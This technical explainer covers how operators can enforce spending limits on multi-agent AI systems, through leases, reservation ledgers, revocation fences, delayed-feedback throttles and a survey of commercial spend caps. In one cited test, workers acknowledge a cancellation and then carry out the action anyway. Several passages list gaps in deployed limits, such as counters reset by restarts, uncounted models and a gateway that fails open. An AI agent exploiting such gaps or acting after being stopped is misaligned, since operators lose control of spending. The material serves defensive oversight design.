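If the price of data is about to change, the server calculates the grant as if the customer will use all of it at the higher price. Suppose a customer has $2, and the price is about to go from $0.10 to $0.20 a megabyte. A grant of 20 megabytes would cost more than $2 if the customer used most of it after the change, so the server grants 10. To avoid granting less than the customer can pay for, the server can make two separate grants, one for use before the change and one for use after it. Calls charged by the minute do not need separate grants, because the number of minutes on each side of the change can be calculated in advance.

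A grant may also have a time limit. When it expires, the equipment must report what the customer has used and request another grant, even if units remain. The server can also require this report at any time. Without these rules, an idle connection could keep money reserved indefinitely.

A call would stop if the equipment waited until the last unit to ask for more, so the standard leaves it to the equipment to ask well in advance. The server can mark a grant as the last one the balance allows and specify what happens when that grant runs out. The equipment might disconnect the customer, limit what they can reach, or redirect them to a page for adding money.

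The standard also addresses "credit fragmentation", in which many small reservations divide up one account. To avoid this, the server can combine grants for several services into one pool and give each service a multiplier that reflects its price. For services at $1 and $0.50 a megabyte, the multipliers might be 10 and 5. A pool of 100 units would cover 10 megabytes of the first, 20 of the second, or 6 of the first and 8 of the second. An operator could likewise let agents draw on one pool for both an expensive model and a cheap one.

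Telephone companies have an easier task than the operator of an AI agent. Their equipment can count prepaid minutes at a known price and disconnect the customer when the last one ends. With many model calls, the operator learns how much was used only after the call finishes. Prepaid charging shows that reservation works at scale when the system can measure use continuously, but it does not show how to handle an unknown final cost.

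### How large should a lease be?

With leases, the checkpoint contacts the central counter once per lease instead of once per action. Large leases mean fewer requests but leave more money with agents that may not need it. If n agents share a limit B and take leases of size q, then:

number of requests = B / q

most money left with other agents = (n − 1) × q

The idle money is what the other agents may still hold when the pool is empty and one agent asks for more. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives (n − 1) × B, where n is the number of agents and B is the total budget. This product does not depend on the size of the lease, so halving the lease halves the idle money and doubles the requests.

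For 20 agents that share $500 and spend up to $3 a minute each:

| Lease | Requests to hand out $500 | Shortest time a lease lasts | Most money left with the other 19 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25 | 20 | 500 seconds | $475 |
| $5 | 100 | 100 seconds | $95 |
| $1 | 500 | 20 seconds | $19 |

The $25 lease is the same as splitting the budget evenly among the agents at the start. With $1 leases, the 20 agents together make at most one request a second, which a database can easily handle, so an operator of a small group has little reason to choose larger leases.

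Small leases also help an operator who wants to stop the agents before the budget runs out. Twenty agents that have just received $5 each can still spend $100 unless the operator can recall the leases. With $1 leases, they can spend only $20.

To be useful, a lease must cover the largest reservation for a single call. An agent with a $1 lease can never start a call that has to reserve $1.20. Khan's three agents with 20 units each had this problem.

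The lease can also shrink as the money runs out. Suppose the counter grants each request a fortieth of what remains, but never less than $1. The first lease is $12.50. After about 100 requests the pool is down to $40, and another 40 requests empty it, so the total is about 140 requests instead of 500. An agent that took an early lease and then went idle could still hold $12.50, so the leases need time limits, like those in telephone charging, to recover the money.

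Time limits are also useful when an agent crashes and can't return its lease. In Syed and Silaghi's system, an agent with a call in progress normally renews its reservation each time a third of the period has passed. If the renewals stop, the reservation expires and the money becomes available to others. The period has to be longer than a brief network failure, because an agent that is still working when its reservation expires may spend money that another agent has already reserved.

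## What can still happen after the limit has been reached?

When an agent reaches its limit, the checkpoint refuses new requests, but work that the agent has already started continues elsewhere. A model provider keeps generating an answer, a payment service keeps processing an order, and a job that the agent scheduled for midnight still starts. A subagent with its own credential can also keep working. Khan (2026) found in *Stop Means Stop* that cancellation and timeouts in common agent frameworks do not always prevent effects that occur afterward.

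An action that finishes late stays within the budget if the operator reserves its maximum cost and holds the reservation until the action ends. It is hard to know when an action has ended, and a reservation that expires too early releases money that the action may still spend.

### How two permitted payments become three

Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang give an example in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*. An operator allows a group of agents two payments, and a coordinating program allots one to each of two workers, A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so after a timeout the coordinator assumes that A has crashed and takes back its allowance. B uses that allowance to make another payment, and then A's original payment completes, bringing the total to three.

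| Event | Free | Reserved | Recorded as spent | Payments actually made |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B receive one unit each | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A reserves its unit and sends a request | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A gets no reply; the coordinator refunds the unit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B spends the refunded unit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A's original payment completes | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

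The free, reserved and spent units add up to two in every row, so the ledger looks correct throughout. The coordinator never hands out more than it holds, the rule that Ye and Tan's framework checks. The error is in the refund, which is based on the assumption that a missing reply means no payment will happen.

A slow payment service could cause many such errors at once. Suppose 20 agents share a limit of 20 payments and each sends one request. If 15 of the requests take longer than the timeout, the coordinator adds 15 payments back to the allowance and those 15 agents try again. If every request eventually completes, the agents make 35 payments. If the second attempts also time out, the coordinator adds those back too, and the total can grow further.

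A longer timeout makes the error rarer but cannot rule it out. When the timeout expires, the coordinator cannot tell whether the service never received the request or accepted it and the reply is late. A refund is safe only if the service never received the request.

Programmers often give each request a unique identifier so that a service performs it only once, however many times the agent sends it. This would stop A's payment from going through twice, but not B's second payment, which is a different request with its own identifier. The operator could try to reverse the extra payment, but Zhu and Wang point out that a reversal can fail or cost money, and that the agents have exceeded their limit either way.

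### Keeping uncertain actions charged

Zhu and Wang propose that an action stay charged against the limit until there is proof of its outcome. Their ledger divides the limit into six amounts, which must always add up to the total:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Available | An agent can spend this amount now |
| In transit | One agent has sent this amount to another, which has not yet accepted it; neither can spend it |
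| Reserved | An agent has set this amount aside for an action it has not yet sent |
| Quarantined | The action may have been sent, and its outcome is unknown |
| Committed | The action succeeded, and this is what it cost |
| Forfeited | The outcome is still unknown, and the operator has permanently given up this amount |
| Issued | The original limit |

In the example, A's unit would become quarantined before A sent its request and stay quarantined after the timeout. B would have no unit available for a second payment, because one would be committed and the other quarantined. When proof of A's payment arrived, A's unit would become committed, and the agents would have made two payments, which is the limit.

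The ledger needs separate entries for reserved and quarantined amounts because programs can crash. After a crash, the system can safely release a reserved amount if its records show that the action was never cleared for sending. It cannot release a quarantined amount, because the request may have been sent. The system therefore has to save the change from reserved to quarantined before it sends the request. A crash between these two steps can leave money held for an action that never happened, but if the system sent the request first, a crash could leave a payment that was never charged in the ledger.

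Proof of success is a signed receipt that gives the actual cost. Suppose an action reserves $10.00 and three calls to a paid service, and the receipt shows that it used $7.30 and one call. The system commits those amounts and returns the unused $2.70 and two calls. It ignores a second copy of the same receipt and rejects a different receipt for the same action.

It is harder to prove that a payment did not happen than that it did. Even if the service replies that it has no record of the payment, the request could still be on its way. The service must also block that request from ever being accepted, which Zhu and Wang call installing a fence. A request accepted before the fence may still complete, so the system can return the money only if the service confirms that it has not accepted the request and never will. Similarly, cancelling a model's answer partway through does not prove that the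 call cost nothing.

Under these rules, the known cost of completed actions plus the maximum cost of uncertain ones never exceeds the limit, so the agents stay within it even if every uncertain action succeeded at its maximum cost.

The protection ties up part of the budget when the operator cannot establish the outcome of a call. Suppose each call reserves $0.60 and costs $0.10, as in an earlier example, and the operator never learns what happened to 2 calls in every 100. The other 98 calls cost $9.80, and the two uncertain ones tie up $1.20, or about 11% of the $11.00 charged to the budget. A faulty or hostile agent could tie up much more by starting actions and leaving them unresolved, so Zhu and Wang advise capping how much each subagent can reserve.

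### Subagents that report the same money

A system can also count the same money twice when it combines the work of finished subagents. Suppose two branches of a task both report the same unspent $40, and a reviewing agent combines their results. If the system adds the two balances, the reviewer receives $80.

Zhu and Wang avoid this by tracking where each part of the budget came from. The system can merge two balances only if they contain no money in common, and it removes the originals in the same step that creates the combined balance. An agent does not gain any of another agent's budget by using that agent's results.

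Retries need a similar rule. If a coordinator sends a subagent $40 and does not receive the acknowledgement, it will send the same transfer again. The subagent has to recognise the transfer's identifier and return its earlier answer, or it will credit itself with $80. The coordinator cannot take the money back after a timeout, because the subagent may have accepted it. The $40 stays in transit until there is a single recorded decision to accept or cancel the transfer.

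### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee holds only if every action that counts toward the limit passes through a trusted gateway. If an agent can also log in directly to a cloud service with a password, or press a payment button in a web browser, it can spend money that the ledger doesn't record. The gateway must also be able to determine each action's maximum charge and prevent the service from exceeding it. A provider that bills for unlimited hidden reasoning does not meet this requirement.

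The third requirement is a service that keeps a reliable record of what it accepted and can block old requests. Zhu and Wang say operators should make weaker claims when a service lacks some of these features. If the service only issues receipts, the operator can avoid unsafe refunds but may never recover the money for an action whose receipt is lost. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can balance even when actual spending exceeds the limit.

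The method also assumes that the databases and gateways run as designed and keep their saved records after a crash. It allows for lost, repeated and delayed messages and for misbehaving agents, but not for a compromised gateway.

### Spending while cut off from other sites

Sites that lose contact with each other lack the same information as the coordinator waiting for a reply. Zhu and Wang prove that if each site must keep approving requests while it is cut off, the only safe option is to divide the budget in advance.

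Suppose two sites each have a record that one payment remains, and the connection between them then fails. If only one of them receives a request, that site has to approve it, because otherwise an available payment would go unused. If both receive requests, each has the same information as if the other had received nothing, so both approve, and the agents make two payments when only one remained.

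Letting each site decide at random does not solve the problem. If each site might approve a request when the other has none, there is some chance that both will approve when both have requests.

Assigning the last payment to one site beforehand avoids the conflict, but the other site must then refuse requests. Money being moved between the sites when the connection fails may be unavailable to both. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget by expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves at several sites, and moving money before a planned disconnection.

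### What the model checks and crash tests cover

Zhu and Wang tested the rules with a model checker, a program that explores every state a small model of a system can reach. Their main model had two agents and two units of budget, and included timeouts, crashes and late completions. The checker found 16,592 distinct states, none of which broke the rules. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the checker found an unsafe refund within a few steps.

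They also built a working prototype from two programs with separate databases. Across ten scenarios, they killed a program nine times, each time just before or after it saved an important change. The tests also included a lost reply and a payment that was accepted before a fence and completed after it. A separate checking program found no violations in the ten scenarios and caught the error in a version deliberately built to refund after a timeout.

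The model checker covered only the small models it explored, so the general guarantee depends on the written proofs and their assumptions. The prototype did not move money between sites or merge budgets from several agents. It used no real AI models or payment providers, so the tests do not measure how often real services leave outcomes unresolved. Zhu and Wang did not release the test code with the paper, and both work for Accentrust, a company that develops technology for governing agents. The argument against timeout refunds is stronger evidence than the tests, because anyone can check it without the code.

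### When has a withdrawn permission stopped having effects?

An operator may respond to an exceeded limit by withdrawing the agent's permissions, but this doesn't prove that the work the agent started has stopped. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, describes an agent that has placed a message in a queue and reserved something with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's credential and sees the agent's process exit. All three steps succeed, but a worker on another machine can still take the message from the queue and complete the transaction.

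An agent's work may continue even after the operator receives confirmation of a step meant to stop it. MCP, a protocol that connects agents to tools, and A2A, a protocol that connects agents to one another, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. Revoking a credential does not by itself stop jobs that the agent has already started with it, and neither does ending the agent's process.

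Zhu and Wang consider a withdrawal complete only when four conditions hold:

- Nobody can issue or extend permissions under the withdrawn authority.
- Every service that could act on that authority has a fence against new actions under it.
- The operator has accounted for every action that a service accepted before its fence.
- Every message between services has a recorded outcome.

The last condition is needed because two services can each correctly report an empty queue while a message is in transit between them. The operator has to match each message sent with a record that the recipient accepted or rejected it, or that it expired. Even when all four conditions hold, the withdrawal does not undo anything that happened before the fences were in place.

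Stopping every subagent that used the permission can also stop work that is still approved. Suppose a subagent works for two departments, and either department's approval is enough for its task. If one department withdraws its approval, the subagent can continue, but only after the system switches the task to the other department's approval. If the task needed both approvals, the subagent has to stop.

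The procedure gives one of three results: the permission has stopped having effects, it has not stopped, or the evidence is insufficient to tell. When the evidence is insufficient, waiting longer never justifies concluding that the effects have stopped. If a service can neither list its pending work nor block it, an outside observer cannot tell whether the service has nothing left to do or still has an action scheduled.

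Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 small cases, all on a local system with no outside providers. In five of them, a worker scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| Operator's response | Late actions accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and a ban on new permissions | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, the ban and a fence at the service | 0 of 2 |

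The worker had scheduled the action before the operator intervened, so a ban on new permissions came too late to stop it. The fence worked because the service checked the permission again when the worker tried to act. These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it matters in practice.

With a fence, the operator also doesn't have to rely on the agents to confirm that they have stopped. In Parakhin's model, an agent that has passed a permission to subagents fully loses it only when all of them have acknowledged the withdrawal. One offline subagent can hold this up, and if the operator stops waiting, the subagent may become active when it reconnects. Its old permission will no longer work if every service it could use has a fence.

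## What happens when a late limit slows agents instead of stopping them?

An operator can respond to high spending by slowing agents down instead of stopping them. This kind of throttle is a feedback loop that compares measured spending with a target and adjusts how fast the agents may spend next. It can, for example, space out their calls, run fewer agents at once or send work to cheaper models. If the measurement is out of date, the throttle corrects for an error that has since changed, and spending can swing above and below the target.

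Some programs that choose a language model for each request already work this way. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes one that picks among three models and uses a feedback pacer to keep costs near a ceiling. In a test with a tight budget, a version without the pacer spent 2.62 times the ceiling in the first phase and 5.50 times in the third. When a call costs more than its allowance, the controller in *Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (2026) becomes less likely to choose an expensive model for the next call. It also compares the recent average cost with an equal share of the budget, and raises or lowers the current task's allowance accordingly. The controller's cost data is only one call old, while a throttle that relies on billing reports may be using data that is many minutes old.

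### An on-off throttle

Suppose an operator wants the 20 agents from the earlier example to average $20 a minute, so the target for total spending is a line that rises to $1,200 after an hour. At their peak the agents spend $60 a minute, and the throttle's information is always 12 minutes old. The throttle lets the agents run at full speed if total spending was below the line 12 minutes ago and pauses them if it was above.

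| Minute | Event | Total compared with the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Agents cross the line at full speed | on target |
| 12 | Throttle pauses the agents | $480 above |
| 36 | The line catches up with the total | on target |
| 48 | Throttle restarts the agents | $240 below |
| 54 | Agents cross the line again | on target |

For the first 12 minutes, the agents spend $60 a minute while the line rises by $20 a minute, so their total spending moves above the line by $40 a minute. During the pause they spend nothing and the line keeps rising. It reaches their total 24 minutes into the pause, but the throttle takes another 12 minutes to react, and by then their total is 12 × $20 = $240 below the line.

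With a target rate r, a peak rate p and a delay d, the swings are:

highest point above the target = (p − r)d

lowest point below the target = rd

The average rate still equals the target, because the agents run at three times the target rate for a third of the time. The difference between the highest and lowest points is always pd, here $720. If the target rate is zero, the first formula gives pd, which is the overshoot when a late limit stops the agents.

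A token bucket that keeps its debt is also an on-off throttle, which is why a stale count overdrew it by (p − r)d. To keep the total under the original line, the operator could lower the target by $480 plus the cost of unfinished calls.

Such cycles are very common in control systems that use switches, according to *Twenty Hopf-like bifurcations in piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2019). *Backlash Identification in Two-Mass Systems by Delayed Relay Feedback* (2018) measured one of these cycles in a mechanical drive. The researchers set a switch to flip at 0.1 radians per second, but the delay made it flip at 0.2. The resulting cycle was stable and hardly drifted.

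Less extreme settings produce smaller swings. If the throttle alternated between $30 and $10 a minute instead of $60 and zero, the total would stay within $120 (12 × $10) of the line. But a group far above the line would take longer to return to it.

### Gradual correction

A throttle can also correct in proportion to the error. Let x be the amount by which total spending exceeds the target line. The throttle uses the error from d minutes ago, x(t − d), and permits spending at a rate of r − k × x(t − d). The gain, k, is the fraction of that error the throttle is set to remove each minute. With a gain of 3% a minute, an excess of $100 reduces the permitted rate by $3 a minute.

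If the agents spend exactly what the throttle permits, the error changes according to:

x′(t) = −k x(t − d)

Frank (2018), in *Time Delays*, a chapter of a control theory textbook, uses this equation to show how a delay can destabilise a simple system. The outcome depends on the product kd, which is the fraction of a steady error that the throttle tries to correct before the effect of its first correction becomes visible. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the standard results:

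| Gain × delay | What happens to a steady initial error |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 1/e (about 0.37) | It shrinks to zero without crossing the target |
| Between 1/e and π/2 (about 1.57) | It swings above and below the target, and the swings die out |
| Exactly π/2 | Swings of constant size are possible |
| Above π/2 | The swings grow |

The first threshold is the largest value of kd at which the error can return smoothly to the target, following x = e^(−λt), where λ is the speed of the return. Substituting this form into the equation gives k = λe^(−λd). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(ed), at λ = 1/d. If kd is greater than 1/e, no value of λ satisfies this equation, so the error has to oscillate.

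For the second threshold, suppose the error swings steadily, as x = cos(ωt). This first satisfies the equation when ω = k and the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so kd = π/2. The throttle then makes its largest cut just as the total returns to the target, which pushes the total as far below the target as it had been above. With a higher gain, each swing is larger than the one before.

With a 12-minute delay, the gain must stay at or below 1/(12e), about 3.1% a minute, to avoid oscillation. Swings grow if the gain exceeds π/24, about 13.1% a minute. The next table shows a group that has been a steady $100 over the line when the throttle begins to correct it.

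| Gain | Gain × delay | Error afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3% a minute | 0.36 | $34 over after 24 minutes, $8 over after 48 |
| 10% a minute | 1.2 | $70 under after 22 minutes, $46 over after 48, then fading |
| 15% a minute | 1.8 | $130 under after 19 minutes, $157 over after 42, then growing |

At 10% a minute, the throttle makes $120 of cuts to correct a $100 excess before it has data on their effect. Frank gives a similar example with a gain of 5, in which a delay of 0.25 produces oscillations that die out and a delay of 0.33 produces oscillations that grow. The gain multiplied by the delay is 1.25 in the first case and 1.65 in the second, on either side of π/2 (about 1.57).

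Swings in real spending cannot grow forever, because the agents' spending rate cannot fall below zero or rise above its peak. Once the total crosses the line, it can rise for at most d minutes before the throttle reacts, so it never gets more than (p − r)d above the line. The maximum overshoot with a badly tuned gradual throttle is therefore no larger than with an on-off one.

Shortening the delay allows a faster correction. With a 2-minute delay, the highest gain without oscillation is about 18% a minute, and an excess falls to a tenth of its size in about 7 minutes. With the 8-hour delay that Snowflake warns of, the limit is 4.6% an hour, and the same reduction takes about 29 hours, so the throttle is of little use for a one-day budget.

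When reports arrive after varying delays, the gain must be even lower to avoid oscillation. Haskovec cites a result for exponentially distributed delays, where most reports arrive quickly and a few arrive very late. To avoid oscillation, the gain times the average delay must be at most 1/4. For an average delay of 12 minutes, this lowers the maximum gain from 3.1% to 2.1% a minute, although with exponentially distributed delays any oscillations always die out.

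### Predicting unreported spending

Many pacing systems respond to more than the latest error. *Media Trading with Censored Auction Prices* (2026) uses a common type, the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, as a benchmark for advertising budgets. This controller adds three corrections, based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. All three are calculated from observed spending, so they are out of date if the observations are.

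A throttle also has a record of its own decisions, which is not out of date. In 1957, Smith proposed a controller that uses such a record, now called the Smith predictor. As *Predictive Control*, a chapter of a textbook by Åström and Hägglund, explains, it subtracts the expected effects of past corrections that are not yet visible. For a spending throttle, this means:

estimated total = latest reported total + expected spending since that report

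Suppose a 12-minute-old report shows that the agents were $100 above the line. Since then, the throttle has limited them to $12 a minute instead of $20, a reduction of $96 over the 12 minutes. They are now an estimated $4 above the line, so the throttle can return to almost the normal rate. Without this estimate, it would keep cutting spending as if they were still $100 above the line.

If the prediction is perfect, engineers can design the controller as though there were no delay. In the textbook's example, a system responds to a new target in the same way whether the delay is 1 or 8 time units, but the response arrives later with the longer delay.

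The prediction fails if the agents' behaviour changes suddenly. Suppose the throttle allows 40 calls a minute at an estimated $0.50 each, for a total of $20 a minute. The agents then move to harder tasks that cost $1.50 per call. They now spend $60 a minute, but the throttle's estimate stays at $20 until the first expensive calls appear in a report. After 12 minutes, the agents are $480 above the line, the same excess as with the on-off throttle. *Predictive Control* gives the general rule that, during the delay, a system responds to a disturbance as if it had no controller.

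The basic method can also leave a permanent error when the controlled quantity accumulates, as total spending does. If agents keep spending $5 a minute more than the throttle expects, the estimate always leaves out 12 minutes of that excess, or $60. Even a controller that corrects for accumulated errors will settle with the total $60 too high. Modified versions remove this error by estimating the disturbance and including it in the prediction. A throttle could do the same by updating its expected cost per call from each report, but only after the report arrives.

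The throttle also needs an accurate estimate of the delay. In one of the textbook's examples, a controller tuned to respond much faster than its delay became unstable when the delay grew by 7%. The chapter concludes that a reasonably reliable controller cannot respond much faster than its delay. In the chapter's comparison of a simple predictive controller with an equally reliable ordinary one, which corrects current and accumulated errors, the two had similar accumulated errors after a sudden disturbance, at 2.4 and 2.0 units. Prediction mainly helps when the operator changes the target, because the controller receives the new target immediately.

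This limitation is serious for AI agents, whose token use varies widely even between runs of the same task, as Bai and colleagues found. It is also consistent with Sarkar's simulation, in which a better controller helped only at short lags. An operator who needs a guarantee can use reservations instead.

Forecasts can also cover spending that has not happened yet. *TokenCast* (2026) adds an agent's confirmed token use to a forecast of what the rest of the run will need, and stops the run if the sum exceeds the budget. The forecast can be set deliberately low, middling or high. In replays of 288 recorded programming runs with seven budgets, *TokenCast* was the only forecasting method tested that completed as many runs as a fixed budget did at all seven sizes. Forecasting can save tokens by ending runs that were unlikely to finish within budget, but a forecast that is too low still lets an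 expensive run continue.

### Snap's tests on small advertising budgets

*Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes how engineers at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, tested several controllers in live advertising auctions. They split traffic between the new controllers and the one Snap already used. Each controller multiplied an advertiser's bids by a number between 0 and 1. Lower bids win fewer auctions, so a lower number slows spending.

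Snap's existing controller changed the multiplier in steps, taking smaller steps if recent changes had gone back and forth. The new design took larger steps for larger errors. The tests used campaigns with small budgets and large audiences. These have a high gain, meaning that a slight change in the multiplier can change spending a great deal.

| Version of the new controller | Pacing error compared with existing controller | Variation in the multiplier |
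| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard steps | +88% | +133% |
| Standard steps, spending averaged over 20 updates | +173% | +210% |
| Standard steps, multiplier averaged over 10 updates | +70% | −3% |
| Slower steps, once spending was steady | −13% | −54% |

Pacing error is the average gap between actual and target spending, as a fraction of the target. With standard steps, the multiplier kept oscillating, and spending surged above the target before collapsing. Apparaju and colleagues attribute this to excessive gain.

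Averaging the spending measurements to reduce noise made the controller's information older. The readings in a 20-reading average are 9.5 updates old on average. Spending rose in a staircase pattern because each correction came late, and the pacing error was about 45% higher than with the standard version. The delay equation predicts this for a controller whose gain is already too high.

Averaging the multiplier instead made it change much more steadily. The paper reports that spending then closely followed the target, which is hard to reconcile with a pacing error 70% higher than the existing controller's.

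Only the slower steps reduced the error, and the 13% improvement applies to campaigns that had already settled. With these steps, campaigns that were still starting up took nearly half a day to reach a steady rate and severely underspent in the meantime. Apparaju and colleagues suggest using large steps for large, persistent errors and small ones near the target, but had not yet tested this. The paper does not report the number of campaigns, the test length or a margin of error, so the pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

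### Bounding the excess at every moment

The controllers in Snap's tests are designed to stay close to a target, but they don't guarantee a maximum excess. *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) proves a maximum for a program that repeatedly chooses among actions with different costs and rewards. Spending exceeds the plan by at most a fixed amount W over any period that begins at the start of the run, and by at most 2W over any period that begins later.

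In this method, no action costs more than one unit. The program keeps a running total of spending minus planned spending and chooses an action that costs nothing whenever that total is above W − 1, so no action can take the total past W. If spending falls more than W below the plan, the program gives up the unused allowance beyond W, so it cannot save up for an unlimited burst later. A separate rule stops all spending when one more action might exceed the whole budget.

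For example, suppose the plan allows half a unit per round and W is 20. After 100 rounds, the program will have spent at most 70 units, 20 more than planned. In any 100 consecutive rounds, it can spend at most 90. These are the rules of a token bucket that holds up to 40 permits and starts half full.

The pauses alone guarantee the spending bound. The harder part of the proof shows that the program loses little reward by pausing if W is large enough. Braverman and colleagues compare the program with the best of a set of strategies that each stay within a distance D of the plan. The shortfall grows roughly in proportion to D. It hardly depends on the number of rounds if rewards and costs are revealed before each choice, but otherwise it also grows with the square root of that number. Some loss is unavoidable because any program must spend or save before it is clear whether a better opportunity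 will come.

The proof makes several assumptions that may not hold for AI agents:

- Every action has a known maximum cost, and the program can always choose one that costs nothing.
- Rewards are roughly limited by costs, so a very cheap action cannot regularly be very valuable.
- After each round at the latest, the program sees the cost and reward of every action it could have taken. An operator usually sees these only for the calls an agent actually made.
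- The program can divide its choice, for instance by taking 30% of one action and 70% of another.

Without the last assumption, the program has to choose whole actions at random. It still never exceeds the total budget, but the bound on each prefix becomes looser and holds only with high probability. With a budget of 1,000 units and a 99% chance of success, the formula adds about 111 units to W.

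The method also assumes that costs are reported immediately. If costs arrived ten rounds late in the example above, the program could continue for ten rounds after it should have paused. Each round could add one unit of spending but half a unit of planned spending, so the excess could reach 25 units instead of 20. Counting each unreported action as a full unit of spending would restore the original bound, but the program would pause more often.

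## How late do deployed limits act, and what has that cost?

Commercial limits on agents vary widely in how late they act. A tool that keeps its own count can stop an agent after its current step, while a budget that relies on billing records may take half a day or more to act. Most providers warn that spending can exceed the limit, but several give no figure for the delay, so customers can't calculate how large the excess might be.

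### Nine limits compared

The table below covers nine limits available in late 2026, three of which appear here for the first time. AWS Budgets is a general tool for tracking cloud bills. Docker's *Budget* describes limits in a tool for running one or more agents. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* covers payment cards that a business can issue, including cards for AI agents to use when shopping. Google's *Billing* gives the terms for Gemini models.

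| Limit | What it counts | When the check happens | Stated delay | Work in progress | Who pays the excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Docker agent budgets | Cost, tokens or working time in one session | Between turns | Up to one turn | The current turn finishes | Not stated |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Estimated cost of requests | Before each request | "Briefly", no figure | Cost counts only once a request ends | Not stated |
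| Stripe cards | Approved purchases | At each purchase | Up to 30 seconds | Sellers can add tips and fees later | The business, from its card balance |
| Google Cloud spend caps | Estimated cost of one service in one project | As estimates arrive | Minutes for AI services | Finishes at the customer's expense | Customer |
| Gemini project caps | Monthly spending of one project | As billing data arrives | Up to about 10 minutes | Batches and agent sessions may run over | Customer |
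| Snowflake agent budgets | Credits used by an agent | Periodically | Up to 8 hours, or 2 with a faster option | Not stated | Not stated |
| AWS Budgets | Billed cost or usage | Up to three times a day | Updates 8 to 12 hours apart | Not stated | Customer |
| OpenAI hard limits | Monthly spending of a project or organization | Not stated | "Not instantaneous", no figure | A little extra use goes through | Not stated |
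| Anthropic spend caps | Monthly cost of an organization | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Docker's tool and Cloudflare's gateway act quickly because they add up costs themselves, while AWS Budgets waits for billing records. Google Cloud's faster estimates cut the wait for cost data to minutes for AI services, according to Nambi (2026) in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. The estimates use list prices and ignore discounts, so a customer with a 30% discount and a $1,000 cap would lose access after about $700 of real spending. For services without a fast estimate, Google Cloud relies on its ordinary cost reports.

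Anthropic describes the limits on its company subscriptions in more detail than those on its API. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*, the system checks the limit before each request and counts the cost afterwards, so the request that crosses the limit still goes through, as with Pydantic's limiter. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes a similar gap, in which requests already in progress can leave a small negative balance.

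Prepaid accounts can also overspend. Google stops a prepaid Gemini account when its credit runs out, but the stop can come late enough for the balance to fall below zero. Google then deducts the debt from the customer's next purchase. A token bucket that keeps its debt works similarly, except that it makes the customer wait after an overrun instead of charging them for it.

Providers often call the possible excess small. OpenAI, for instance, writes that recorded spending can "slightly exceed" a hard limit. That is reasonable for one program making one call at a time, but the excess grows with the peak spending rate. If the provider doesn't state the delay, an operator who needs a safety margin would have to measure it by testing the limit.

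Some of these limits don't stop anything unless the customer sets them up to. When spending reaches a chosen threshold, a Snowflake budget runs a small program, which the customer has to write so that it withdraws access to the agent. This works only if users can't reach the agent through another role. AWS Budgets can apply a policy that prevents an account from starting new resources, but the policy does not by itself shut down those already running.

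### Spending that a limit never counts

A fast check doesn't help if the limit never records the spending. Docker's tool can only add up the cost of models it has prices for, so a model on a private server adds nothing to the total. An agent using that model could run indefinitely under a $5 cap. Docker shows a warning when this happens and lets the operator enter a price. A token cap would still work.

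Anthropic takes the opposite approach in a gateway that companies can run for their own developers. If the gateway doesn't recognise a model, it charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Pydantic's limiter never records answers that a program abandons partway, but the gateway charges for the text already sent, at about one token for every four characters. If its database doesn't respond within two seconds, though, the gateway lets requests through without applying its caps, unless the operator has configured it to refuse them.

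A limit can also fail to count usage that starts in a different product. If someone starts a request in Snowflake CoWork, a separate product, and CoWork calls an agent, Snowflake attributes the cost to CoWork, so a budget that covers only the agent doesn't include it. Similarly, Anthropic warns that a spending limit on a customer's default workspace might not count or stop sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The organization-wide limit does cover them.

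A limit can also act late because its count has been reset. Docker's tool keeps its counts in memory, so restarting the server sets them back to zero, even when the agent resumes a saved conversation. With a budget of $10 and nine restarts, an agent could spend $100. Moving a Gemini project to a different billing account resets its recorded spending to zero.

Google Cloud lets customers lift a cap after it has blocked a service. The cap then stays off until the next month unless the customer raises the amount. A customer who lifts it on the 5th to finish an urgent job could leave the project uncapped for more than three weeks.

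### The overshoot bound for AWS Budgets and a Stripe card

Suppose an operator relies on AWS Budgets to limit spending by 20 agents that each cost $10 an hour, roughly the rate *SPOQ* estimated for runaway agents. Together they cost $200 an hour. If they cross the limit just after AWS Budgets updates and the next update comes 12 hours later, they can overshoot by $2,400, plus a few dollars for unfinished calls.

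The overshoot could be higher, because an update includes only usage that has reached the billing records, which AWS refreshes at least once a day. If the spending took a full day to appear, the overshoot would be $4,800. If the operator received only an email and read it eight hours later, the overshoot would grow by another $1,600. Such delays are tolerable for tracking a monthly cloud bill, but not well suited to agents that can spend a month's budget overnight.

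The Stripe card has a much shorter delay, but an agent can spend money faster by shopping than by calling a model. Stripe can take up to 30 seconds to add a purchase to a card's running total. Suppose an agent's card has Stripe's default limit of $500 a day, the operator caps each purchase at $100, and the agent can buy something every 5 seconds. The agent can then spend up to $600 in any 30 seconds, so it can exceed the daily limit by up to $600, for a total of $1,100 in approved purchases.

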